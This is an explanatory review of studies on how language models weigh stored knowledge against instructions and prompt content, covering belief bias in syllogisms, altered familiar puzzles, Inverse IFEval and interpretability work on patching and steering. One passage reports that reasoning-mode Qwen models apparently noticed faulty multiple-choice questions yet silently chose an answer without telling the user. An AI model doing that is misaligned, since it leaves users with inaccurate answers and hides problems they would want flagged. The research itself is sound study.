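In the version of their study published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024, Lampinen and colleagues compared people with five models, including GPT-3.5 and several versions of PaLM 2. They wrote 12 sets of four arguments. Each set used the same three things, such as reptiles, animals and flowers, in valid and invalid arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions. The prompt asked models and people to "assume that the first two sentences in the argument are true" and to decide whether the conclusion followed. All five models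 and the people still showed a content effect, mainly by accepting invalid arguments because their conclusions were believable.

The researchers then removed the instructions for some of the models, and in most cases the results hardly changed. Stating that the premises were true had apparently done little to make these models judge the logic alone. The clearest exception was Chinchilla, which showed a much stronger content effect without instructions on an easier task, completing sentences such as "If seas are smaller than puddles, then puddles are…". But the instructions for that task were only to give the best completion, not to set beliefs aside. They may have helped just by making clear what kind of answer to give.

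An instruction can also seem to remove belief bias by creating a bias toward one answer. The researchers normally adjusted the models' scores for how likely each answer was before the model saw the question. Without this adjustment, several models given the instructions called every syllogism valid, regardless of its content or logic. When the researchers removed the instructions, the models said "valid" less indiscriminately, but the content effects were strong again.

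Common sense can also help with logic. In another task, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To check the rule, you have to turn over the D and the 7, but most people choose the D and the 3. Both people and models did better when the rule was realistic, such as having to show a passport before travelling abroad. Telling a model to ignore common sense could therefore remove something that helps it reason correctly.

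Later research seems to have focused more on other remedies than on repeating the comparison with and without instructions. The 2026 edition of SemEval, the contest that used the BRAINTEASER puzzles in 2024, included a task on separating logical form from content. The task's English data consist of 960 syllogisms, balanced for validity and believability, according to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026). In one, the premises are that not all dogs are fish and that no fish are mammals, and the conclusion that every dog is a mammal is true but doesn't follow from them.

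The organisers measure the gap in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments and the gap between believable and unbelievable ones, then average the two to get the total content effect. Three imaginary systems show why both gaps are needed, if we ignore the direction of each.

| System | Accuracy | Gap by validity | Gap by believability | Total content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always judges the logic correctly | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
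| Always answers "valid" | 50% | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Accepts whatever is believable | 50% | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The announced ranking divided accuracy by this total, which gives tiny differences too much weight. A system with 95% accuracy and a content effect of one point would score 95, while one with 96% accuracy and an effect of two points would score 48. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) criticises the contest's main measure for this kind of sensitivity, which is a bigger problem when the test is small.

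Some of the successful systems didn't have a language model judge the arguments. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) reduced each argument to its logical form, partly with a model's help, then looked it up in a table of the 24 valid forms, and got a perfect score on the basic English task. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* reports that a small model, Qwen 3 4B, showed a strong content effect when it judged arguments itself but was useful for translating them into formulas for a logic program. Removing the content was evidently more reliable than counting on a small model to ignore it.

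### Familiar problems with a changed condition

*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* tests models on familiar problems with an added or changed condition. Reasoning can be switched on or off in four of the models, which isolates the effect of reasoning better than the comparisons in *PHANTOM RECALL* did.

Its 84 mathematical problems come from AIME, an American school competition, and the MATH500 benchmark. One model proposed five changes to each original problem, another filtered them, and a person with mathematical training checked what was left. In one example, the original problem is to find the probability that a runner wins exactly five of six races. In the changed version there is only one race, which the runner has already won, so the probability of winning exactly one is 1. The other 80 items are puzzles changed to make them trivial. One is to measure three gallons with several jugs, one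 of which holds three gallons. Another is to find the heavier coin among 12 that are described as identical.

To measure how far a model slides back to the original problem, the researchers split its written reasoning into paragraphs and compare each one with two model solutions:

contamination ratio = paragraphs closer to the original solution / all paragraphs

If eight of 20 paragraphs are closer to the original solution, the ratio is 40%. Accuracy hardly changed until the ratio reached about 40%, then fell sharply. In wrong answers, the ratio also rose as the reasoning went on. The comparison uses a general measure of text similarity, so a model that mentions the famous problem only to reject it probably raises its ratio.

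The researchers describe three types of failure. A model may keep reinterpreting a clear condition until it finds a more familiar one, assume the condition is a mistake, or follow only part of the prompt. In one problem, the prompt said that *z* was a positive real number, but models treated it as a complex number.

The table shows ordinary accuracy with reasoning switched off and then on.

| Model | Changed AIME problems | Changed MATH500 problems | Trivial puzzles |
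|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 43.4% → 29.6% | 47.1% → 30.6% | 67.7% → 37.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 42.7% → 20.8% | 53.5% → 23.3% | 64.5% → 38.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.7% → 46.7% | 36.0% → 32.0% | 73.3% → 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.2% → 46.1% | 49.8% → 48.0% | 65.9% → 65.6% |

Reasoning never helped. With it, both Qwen models did much worse on every test, and Claude did much worse on the puzzles. The other differences are small enough that they could be chance.

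Even when the Qwen models failed, they usually seem to have noticed the conditions. Another model judged whether the first 15 paragraphs of each response contained steps like those in the correct solution. On the puzzles, Qwen3-32B passed this check in 96% of attempts with reasoning on and 84% with it off. But only 38% of the passing attempts were right with reasoning on, compared with 74% with it off. The model had often started on something like the right solution and then abandoned it.

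The mathematical results are less reliable because the answer key contains mistakes. Of the six sample problems printed in the paper, two have wrong answers. One answer includes −1 as a solution to an equation, though substituting −1 would mean dividing by zero. Another gives 1/36 as the smallest possible value of a fraction that can be as small as 1/84. A third problem asks for a minimum that doesn't exist. Errors like these penalise careful work, so reasoning mode may deserve better scores than it got. The sample puzzles have no such errors, and reasoning hurt performance most on the puzzles.

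### Whether the model is repairing a typing error

Someone who sends a model a competition problem with a strange condition may well have copied it wrongly, so solving the usual problem could be a sensible guess. The same could be true of an altered riddle.

*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* tested this possibility with Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode. One remedy was a hint, in three versions, that the problem contained no typing errors and that the model had to follow it as written. The other was to cut the reasoning off after a set number of tokens, the short pieces of text that models produce. The paper also applied both remedies to the original problems, which makes this a paired test.

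| Condition | Changed AIME | Original AIME | Changed MATH500 | Original MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 29.6% | 72.8% | 30.6% | 85.5% |
| Reasoning cut off at 2,000 tokens | 51.5% | 28.7% | 42.0% | 68.0% |
| Hint 1 | 42.7% | 75.7% | 40.5% | 85.5% |
| Hint 2 | 37.5% | 73.5% | 37.0% | 85.0% |
| Hint 3 | 36.0% | 69.9% | 32.0% | 87.0% |

Cutting the reasoning short helped on the changed problems but badly hurt performance on the originals, which need long solutions. The three hints look much better, since each raised both scores on the changed problems, by one to 13 points, and none moved a score on the originals by more than three.

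The researchers are more pessimistic, stressing that the model kept falling back on familiar patterns and that some hints hurt its performance on the original problems. The first point is fair, since the model got most of the changed problems wrong even with the best hint. The second rests on differences well within the margin of error. The gains are also uncertain, because the test had only 84 problems and four attempts at each, but this is some of the best evidence so far that an instruction can improve a model's judgement and not just move its default answer. A likely reason is that "this problem is correct as written" is true of both the original and changed problems, so the model can apply it to all of them without being misled.

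So suspected typing errors probably explain some of the failures. With the best hint, Qwen3-32B scored about as well on the AIME problems as it did with reasoning switched off, and it closed most of the gap on MATH500. Other failures are harder to excuse this way. One puzzle stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem (a well-known puzzle about moving discs between pegs), and a model dismissed that statement as a typo, even though people don't write a whole sentence of denial by accident.

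### Output that goes against training habits

Developers train models on example answers that are correct, tidy and well formatted. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could do the opposite when asked. Its 1,012 prompts, half in Chinese and half in English, include requests to answer ten easy questions but get exactly five right, to put a set number of typos in each sentence, and to give ten pieces of advice without lists or separate paragraphs.

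One type of question contains no unusual instruction. In one example, a factory has one workshop that makes 36 televisions a day and another that makes 40, and the question is how many they make in 20 days. The answer is 1,520, but the options run from 1,516 to 1,519. A good response points out that none of them is right.

These are the English scores for the ordinary and reasoning versions of Qwen3-235B on six of the eight types.

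| What the model has to do | Ordinary | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Get some answers wrong on purpose | 21.9% | 58.4% |
| Use an unusual format | 21.7% | 57.9% |
| Make deliberate language errors | 35.7% | 56.6% |
| Answer under conditions that contradict the facts | 51.9% | 68.5% |
| Write code without comments | 85.4% | 79.7% |
| Notice that the question is faulty | 34.8% | 5.9% |

Reasoning greatly helped the model meet most of the stated demands but made it much worse at pointing out a fault that nobody had mentioned. The smaller Qwen3-30B showed the same drop on faulty questions, as did both models in Chinese. Any of these models can multiply 76 by 20, so the reasoning versions probably noticed the mismatch and picked an option anyway, though the scores alone don't prove this.

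This seems to conflict with *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, which penalises models for not accepting a question as written, whereas this type of question penalises them for accepting a faulty one. But a model can do well on both by working from the question as written and pointing out anything that looks wrong. Reasoning made Qwen models worse on both tests, which suggests that they resolve oddities without telling the user. Reasoning doesn't have to have this effect. Among OpenAI's models, o3-mini got 62.6% of the faulty questions right and GPT-5 got 60.0%, compared with 51.9% for GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before replying.

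Few people want a model to get half its answers wrong, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such demands are artificial. They argue that strange requests test how well a model follows instructions unlike those it practised in training. Model rankings support the idea that this is a separate skill. The ordinary version of Qwen3-235B came fifth on IFEval, a standard test of following instructions, and 15th on this one.

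### Model size and reasoning mode

Larger models often did better in the newer studies, unlike in the Inverse Scaling Prize, but these studies don't show that size solves the problem. In *Inverse IFEval*, larger Qwen3 models did better overall. Lampinen and colleagues found that larger models were generally more accurate on logical tasks but didn't necessarily have weaker content effects. On the changed AIME problems, Qwen2.5's score rose from 24.6% with 1.5 billion parameters to 51.5% with 7 billion, then fell to 48.5% with 14 billion and 45.8% with 32 billion.

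The evidence on reasoning is more mixed. Malek and colleagues found that reasoning models did better than others on trivial versions of famous puzzles, while *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* found that switching reasoning on lowered performance. But in the same study, o4-mini scored 38.5% on the changed MATH500 problems with a high reasoning setting and 26.5% with a low one. Reasoning also seems to help with altered pictures. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), three reasoning models got more than 26% right when counting the pieces on chessboards with one piece missing or replaced, while two other models stayed below 10%.

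This may depend partly on what the model uses its reasoning for. A model told to leave out paragraph breaks or to get five answers wrong can use its reasoning to check its draft against the instruction. When a problem resembles a famous one, reasoning also lets the model reconstruct the famous solution. The large differences between Qwen and Gemini suggest that training matters at least as much. All of these results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and newer models may no longer have this habit.

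### What carries over to lateral-thinking puzzles

The difficulty with base 9 mostly doesn't apply to the cowboy puzzle. Base 9 arithmetic requires a model to apply an unfamiliar rule correctly at every step, while the puzzle requires almost nothing more once the model reads "Wednesday" as the name of a horse. A model can therefore be bad at made-up arithmetic and good at lateral thinking, or the reverse.

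*Executable Counterfactuals* makes the related criticism that the base-9 test's prompt contains everything the model needs. In its own harder questions, based on school mathematics problems, the model must first infer a hidden value from what happened and then apply the change. GPT-4o got 93.1% right when it only had to apply a stated change and 68.6% when it also had to infer the hidden value. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 95.1% to 82.2%. A hidden number is easier to search for than a hidden meaning because it is clear what kind of thing is missing, so the gap could well be larger for lateral puzzles.

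Replacing the content with symbols worked well for syllogisms but would make the cowboy puzzle impossible to solve. If "Wednesday" becomes X, nothing in the puzzle suggests that X could be a horse. Belief bias is more relevant, because a model that rejects valid arguments for having odd conclusions might also reject the idea that Wednesday is a horse. But unlike someone checking whether a syllogism is valid, a puzzle solver has to consider plausibility to choose between a horse called Wednesday and a four-day blackout.

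The hint that the wording is correct may be the most useful thing to borrow. If a puzzle says the cowboy left on Wednesday after two days, a model could treat "Wednesday" as a mistake for "Sunday". The hint rules out that reading without giving away which word to reinterpret. In the plain version, where the days add up, the same hint gives the model no reason to bring in a horse. Researchers would still have to test the hint on puzzles, where a model that takes every word as correct may simply conclude that the story is impossible.

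## Measurements inside models: stored knowledge against instructions

When a model fails to follow an instruction, its answer doesn't show why. A model told to look for an unusual meaning might still answer that the cowboy spent two days in bed. The explanation involving the horse may never have been represented inside the model, or it may have been represented but rated less likely than the bed. Stronger wording might change the answer if the horse explanation narrowly lost, but not if it was never represented. Researchers can investigate this by measuring and changing what happens inside a model while it answers. Nobody seems to have done so with lateral-thinking puzzles, but there are studies of false statements, logic, idioms and questions like the one about the car wash.

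### Layers, patching and steering

A language model represents each token of a prompt as a long list of numbers, called the token's internal state. This state passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it. Within the layers, components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's state into a score for every possible next token.

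Researchers can examine a model's internal state by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the state's numbers whether, for example, an argument is valid. If the probe succeeds, the state contains that information, but the model may not be using it.

Activation patching tests whether a model's internal state affects its answer. Suppose a prompt says that the capital of France is London, asks for the capital, and tells the model to ignore the text. A researcher saves the model's state at one layer, then runs the same prompt with an instruction to follow the text and pastes in the saved state. If the answer switches from London to Paris, the saved state contained information that affects which answer the model gives.

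In steering, researchers push the state in a chosen direction. They often find the direction by averaging the states for two kinds of prompt, such as true and false statements, and subtracting one average from the other. They then add a multiple of the result, v, to the state h while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards one kind and a negative α towards the other.

### Two answers in competition

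Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, gave models prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". A model that follows the text answers "Google" instead of the stored fact, "Apple". All 10,000 prompts used facts that the model got right without the false statement. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers, followed the text 96% of the time. Pythia-6.9B, a larger open model, did so about 70% of the time.

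The researchers converted the model's internal state into word scores after each layer to compare the two answers. Both scores rose through the layers, so the stored fact was present even when the false word scored higher. Two attention heads in GPT-2 contributed most to favoring the stored fact, mainly by lowering the score of "Google" rather than raising the score of "Apple". When the researchers increased these heads' attention to the false word fivefold, the stored fact scored higher 50% of the time instead of 4%. The same change to three heads in Pythia raised the rate from 30% to 50%.

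A model can therefore represent an answer that is outweighed by another, and a small internal change can make the model give it. This result is weaker evidence about instructions, because GPT-2 never learned to follow them and repeating a word from the prompt is one of the easiest things a model can do. The mechanism may also differ in newer models. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main findings on GPT-2 and Pythia but found that attention heads were much less specialised in Llama 3.1 8B.

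### One direction for text or memory

*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, 2024) adds a real instruction. Each prompt contains a false statement, a question, and an instruction either to ignore the text or to rely only on it. A model gets credit only if it answers correctly under both instructions, for example "Paris" under one and "London" under the other. As in a paired test, a model that always ignores the text or always relies on it earns no credit.

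After fine-tuning, the instruction-following versions of Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-v0.3 7B scored 85–95%. Llama scored about 88% with ten worked examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning. It did worse when it had to reason from the false statement, and much worse on arithmetic. One arithmetic prompt contains the statement 5 = 9 and the problem (5 + 1)/2, whose answer is 5 if the model uses the statement and 3 if it doesn't.

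The researchers then used patching to find which layers of the fine-tuned Llama determine the source of its answer. When they copied the output of the attention heads in layers 12 to 16 from a prompt with one instruction to a prompt with the other, the answer switched. The answer from the text didn't become likely until after layer 24, so the model apparently selects a source before it retrieves the answer.

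Next, they looked in layer 16 for a single direction that carries this choice. They trained a direction u, of length 1, so that swapping only the part of the state that lies along it would switch the answer. To steer the model, they replaced that part with a fixed amount:

h′ = h − (u · h)u + cu

Here u · h measures how far the state lies along u. Setting c to 6 makes the model follow the text, and setting it to −6 makes it follow stored knowledge. The fine-tuned Llama scored 83% when setting c replaced the written instruction, compared with 95% when it had the instruction.

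The same direction worked in versions of Llama that Minder and colleagues hadn't trained for the task. With steering, the ordinary instruction-following version scored 73%, far better than with the written instruction. The base version, which has only learned to predict text, scored 0% without examples, but when the prompt included ten examples, steering worked even better on it than on the fine-tuned version. The researchers found similar directions in Gemma and Mistral, and each also worked in versions of its own model that hadn't been trained for the task.

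The 73% is the most useful result for anyone writing prompts, because ordinary Llama could already choose between the two sources even though the written instruction often failed to make it do so. Versions of Llama that did better at the task also had a larger difference between the two instructions along this direction (correlation 0.91). An instruction can therefore act through this direction, and it may fail because it moves the model only part of the way.

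Minder and colleagues caution that both steering and fine-tuning work best when the model can copy its answer from the text, but the text of the cowboy puzzle doesn't contain the answer.

### Steering against believable conclusions

Instructions did little to weaken belief bias in the models that Lampinen and colleagues tested. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked for the cause inside ten open models. One of their test arguments is valid but has an unbelievable conclusion: all canines are cats and all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats. When Qwen2.5-32B answered without writing out its reasoning, it labelled every valid argument with a believable conclusion as valid, but only 61% of those with an unbelievable one.

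Bertolazzi and colleagues calculated one direction that separates "valid" from "invalid" and another that separates "true" from "false". The two directions were fairly similar in both of the main models they studied, with a cosine similarity between 0.48 and 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Comparisons with unrelated concepts stayed close to zero. Pushing a model along the truth direction could also change whether it judged an argument valid. The researchers suspect that the similarity comes from the training data, because most valid arguments that people write also have true premises.

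To separate validity from truth, the researchers took the model's average internal state while it judged validity, subtracted the average while it judged truth, and steered the model with the difference. In this table, 0 means that believability has no influence on the model's verdicts, and 1 means that it determines them completely.

| Model | Content effect, no help | With a chain of thought | With steering |
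|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.348 | 0.096 | 0.072 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.213 | 0.014 | 0.043 |

Steering raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy only slightly, from 81.6% to 82.2%. The paper reports a rise from 86.5% to 96.7% for Qwen3-14B, but it also gives 96.7% for that model with a chain of thought, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.

The chain of thought, which needs only a prompt, reduced the bias about as much as steering did. The two directions stayed about as similar as before, so a prompt can improve a model's judgement even if the internal overlap that seems to cause the bias remains.

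In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) steered smaller models using the difference between the models' internal states before right and wrong answers. They measured the content effect differently, in percentage points, so their figures aren't comparable with those above.

| Model | Accuracy | Content effect |
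|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.2% → 73.6% | 44.0 → 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% → 85.1% | 30.8 → 14.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.0% → 83.3% | 8.5 → 1.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.9% → 89.9% | 5.4 → 1.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.8%, no gain | 17.5, no gain |

These are the best results from a range of steering strengths, so they probably overstate the benefit somewhat. Llama 3.2 3B didn't benefit overall at any strength. Steering it in one direction helped with valid arguments and in the other with invalid ones, much like a prompt that changes the default answer without improving judgement.

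Valentino and colleagues got around this by choosing which way to push separately for each argument. They compared the model's state with saved states from arguments of known validity, guessed from the closest matches whether the new argument was valid, and pushed accordingly. Accuracy rose to 92.6% and the content effect fell to 4.0. The method comes close to telling the model the answer, since a separate classifier judges validity first, but it does show that the model's state contained better information about validity than its answers did.

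Steering made the three models tested for side effects slightly worse at predicting ordinary English text. On ProntoQA, another test of deduction, Gemma 2 9B fell from 62.2% to 52.2%, though the other two models gained three or four points. Gemma also fell from 92.0% to 85.6% on Rulebreakers, which tests whether a model can tell when formal logic and the facts lead to different conclusions. The drop on Rulebreakers makes sense, because a model needs its factual knowledge to notice the conflict.

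Steering along a direction can also fail to have the effect its label suggests. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) reports a small test with Gemma-3-12B. Boosting three internal features that had seemed related to reasoning never improved accuracy and usually lowered it.

*The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) compares models' internal states on questions that need reasoning with their states on questions that need only recall, such as what the capital of the USA is. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts that one direction in these states can separate the two kinds of question, but points out that studying a single version of a model can't show whether the direction survives further training. The distinction is relevant to altered riddles, but they are a harder case because recall and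 reasoning lead to different answers to the same question.

### Ambiguous words and idioms

Studies of ambiguity are closer to the cowboy puzzle because the model has to choose a meaning. *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (2026) used made-up words, each combining the meanings of two ordinary words. In neutral sentences, the models' internal states for these words leaned towards the more frequent meaning, as the frequency explanation predicts.

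In *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied 245 idioms, mainly in Llama 3.2 1B. They gave the model sentences such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so" and looked at the next word. "Old" or "sick" fits the figurative meaning, while "angry" or "mad" fits the literal one.

The earliest layers retrieved the figurative meaning and suppressed the literal one. Disabling the attention heads in one of those layers lowered the probability of figurative continuations by 30 percentage points and raised that of literal ones by 16. A separate path through the model still carried the literal meaning to the final prediction. An earlier sentence about a vending machine that ate the man's coins could also shift the model towards the literal reading.

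This is the best evidence that a model can settle on a default reading while keeping another available. But the literal meaning of "kick the bucket" follows directly from the words, whereas no dictionary gives "horse" as a meaning of "Wednesday". Oh and colleagues also selected idioms for having literal meanings that people find plausible. The vending machine adds a fact about the situation, so it works more like a hint than an instruction.

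A second reading can be present in a model but hard to detect. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, found that states for different senses of a word such as "bank" were furthest apart in the middle layers. These states became more alike in the late layers, where the models' predictions differed most. A researcher who compared only the late-layer states could wrongly conclude that the model had merged the two senses.

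Their patching results, which they take to show that late states determine the output, are harder to interpret. One pair is "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". These models process text from left to right, so the state at "bank" is the same in both sentences, and swapping it would change nothing.

### Unstated requirements

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, examined the internals of two open models as they answered everyday questions like the one about the car wash. They used 100 scenarios from the 500-prompt benchmark in *The Model Says Walk*, which they also worked on. A probe distinguished prompts with an unstated requirement from versions without it with 94.5% accuracy in Qwen3-14B and 88.0% in GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers conclude that the models know the requirement but don't reliably use it.

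The probe results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the two versions in that benchmark were poorly matched and the probe may have detected differences in wording. In GPT-OSS-20B, the probe was already 87.5% accurate at layer 4, which is early for a model to have inferred an unstated requirement.

The researchers ran a more direct test by patching, copying the final token's state from a prompt that stated the requirement into one that left it unstated. In Qwen3-14B, the average preference for the right answer rose from about 4 to 1 to about 2,400 to 1. In GPT-OSS-20B, it hardly changed. The requirement may not influence that model's answer in the same way, or the researchers may have patched the wrong layer, since they tried only one.

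The Qwen result may be flawed because the copied state could have contained the answer as well as the requirement. If it had contained only the answer, copying it should have done great damage in the versions without the requirement, where the opposite answer is right. The odds of the right answer in those versions fell from about 5 to 1 to about 2 to 1, a real but much smaller effect. Copying states from unrelated scenarios would help settle this, but the paper mentions such a control without reporting its results.

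The paper also argues that prompts can't fix the problem. Across ten models, four instructions raised accuracy by only one to four points on average when the requirement applied, and lowered it by 42 to 48 points when it didn't. These results conflict with those from the stricter matched pairs, where most of the same instructions made little difference. The marking may explain the conflict, since a language model again judged the answers, a method Li and colleagues consider unreliable for versions without the requirement. One table in the newer paper also lists a negative accuracy, which is impossible. The patching results don't depend on the judge, but they don't show what any instruction does inside a model.

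### From choosing an answer to finding one

Most of these experiments offer the model two ready-made answers, such as London and Paris or "valid" and "invalid". A direction that switches between them can't supply any other answer, such as the horse in the cowboy puzzle.

The models are also small and open, with at most 32 billion parameters, because outside researchers can't examine the internal states of the leading closed models. Most of the measurements are of the model's internal state just before a short answer. A model in reasoning mode may come up with the horse, reject it and return to it over thousands of tokens, which a single state wouldn't capture.

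Researchers could still test this by giving an open model new puzzles and tracking the score of a word from the solution, such as "name", through the layers, with and without an instruction to look for an unusual meaning. If the score stayed near zero in both cases, the instruction would have nothing to strengthen. If the score rose but stayed below that of the commonsense answer, patching could show which layers lowered it. Researchers would also need to run the same test on the plain version of each puzzle, to check that the instruction wasn't only changing the model's default reading.
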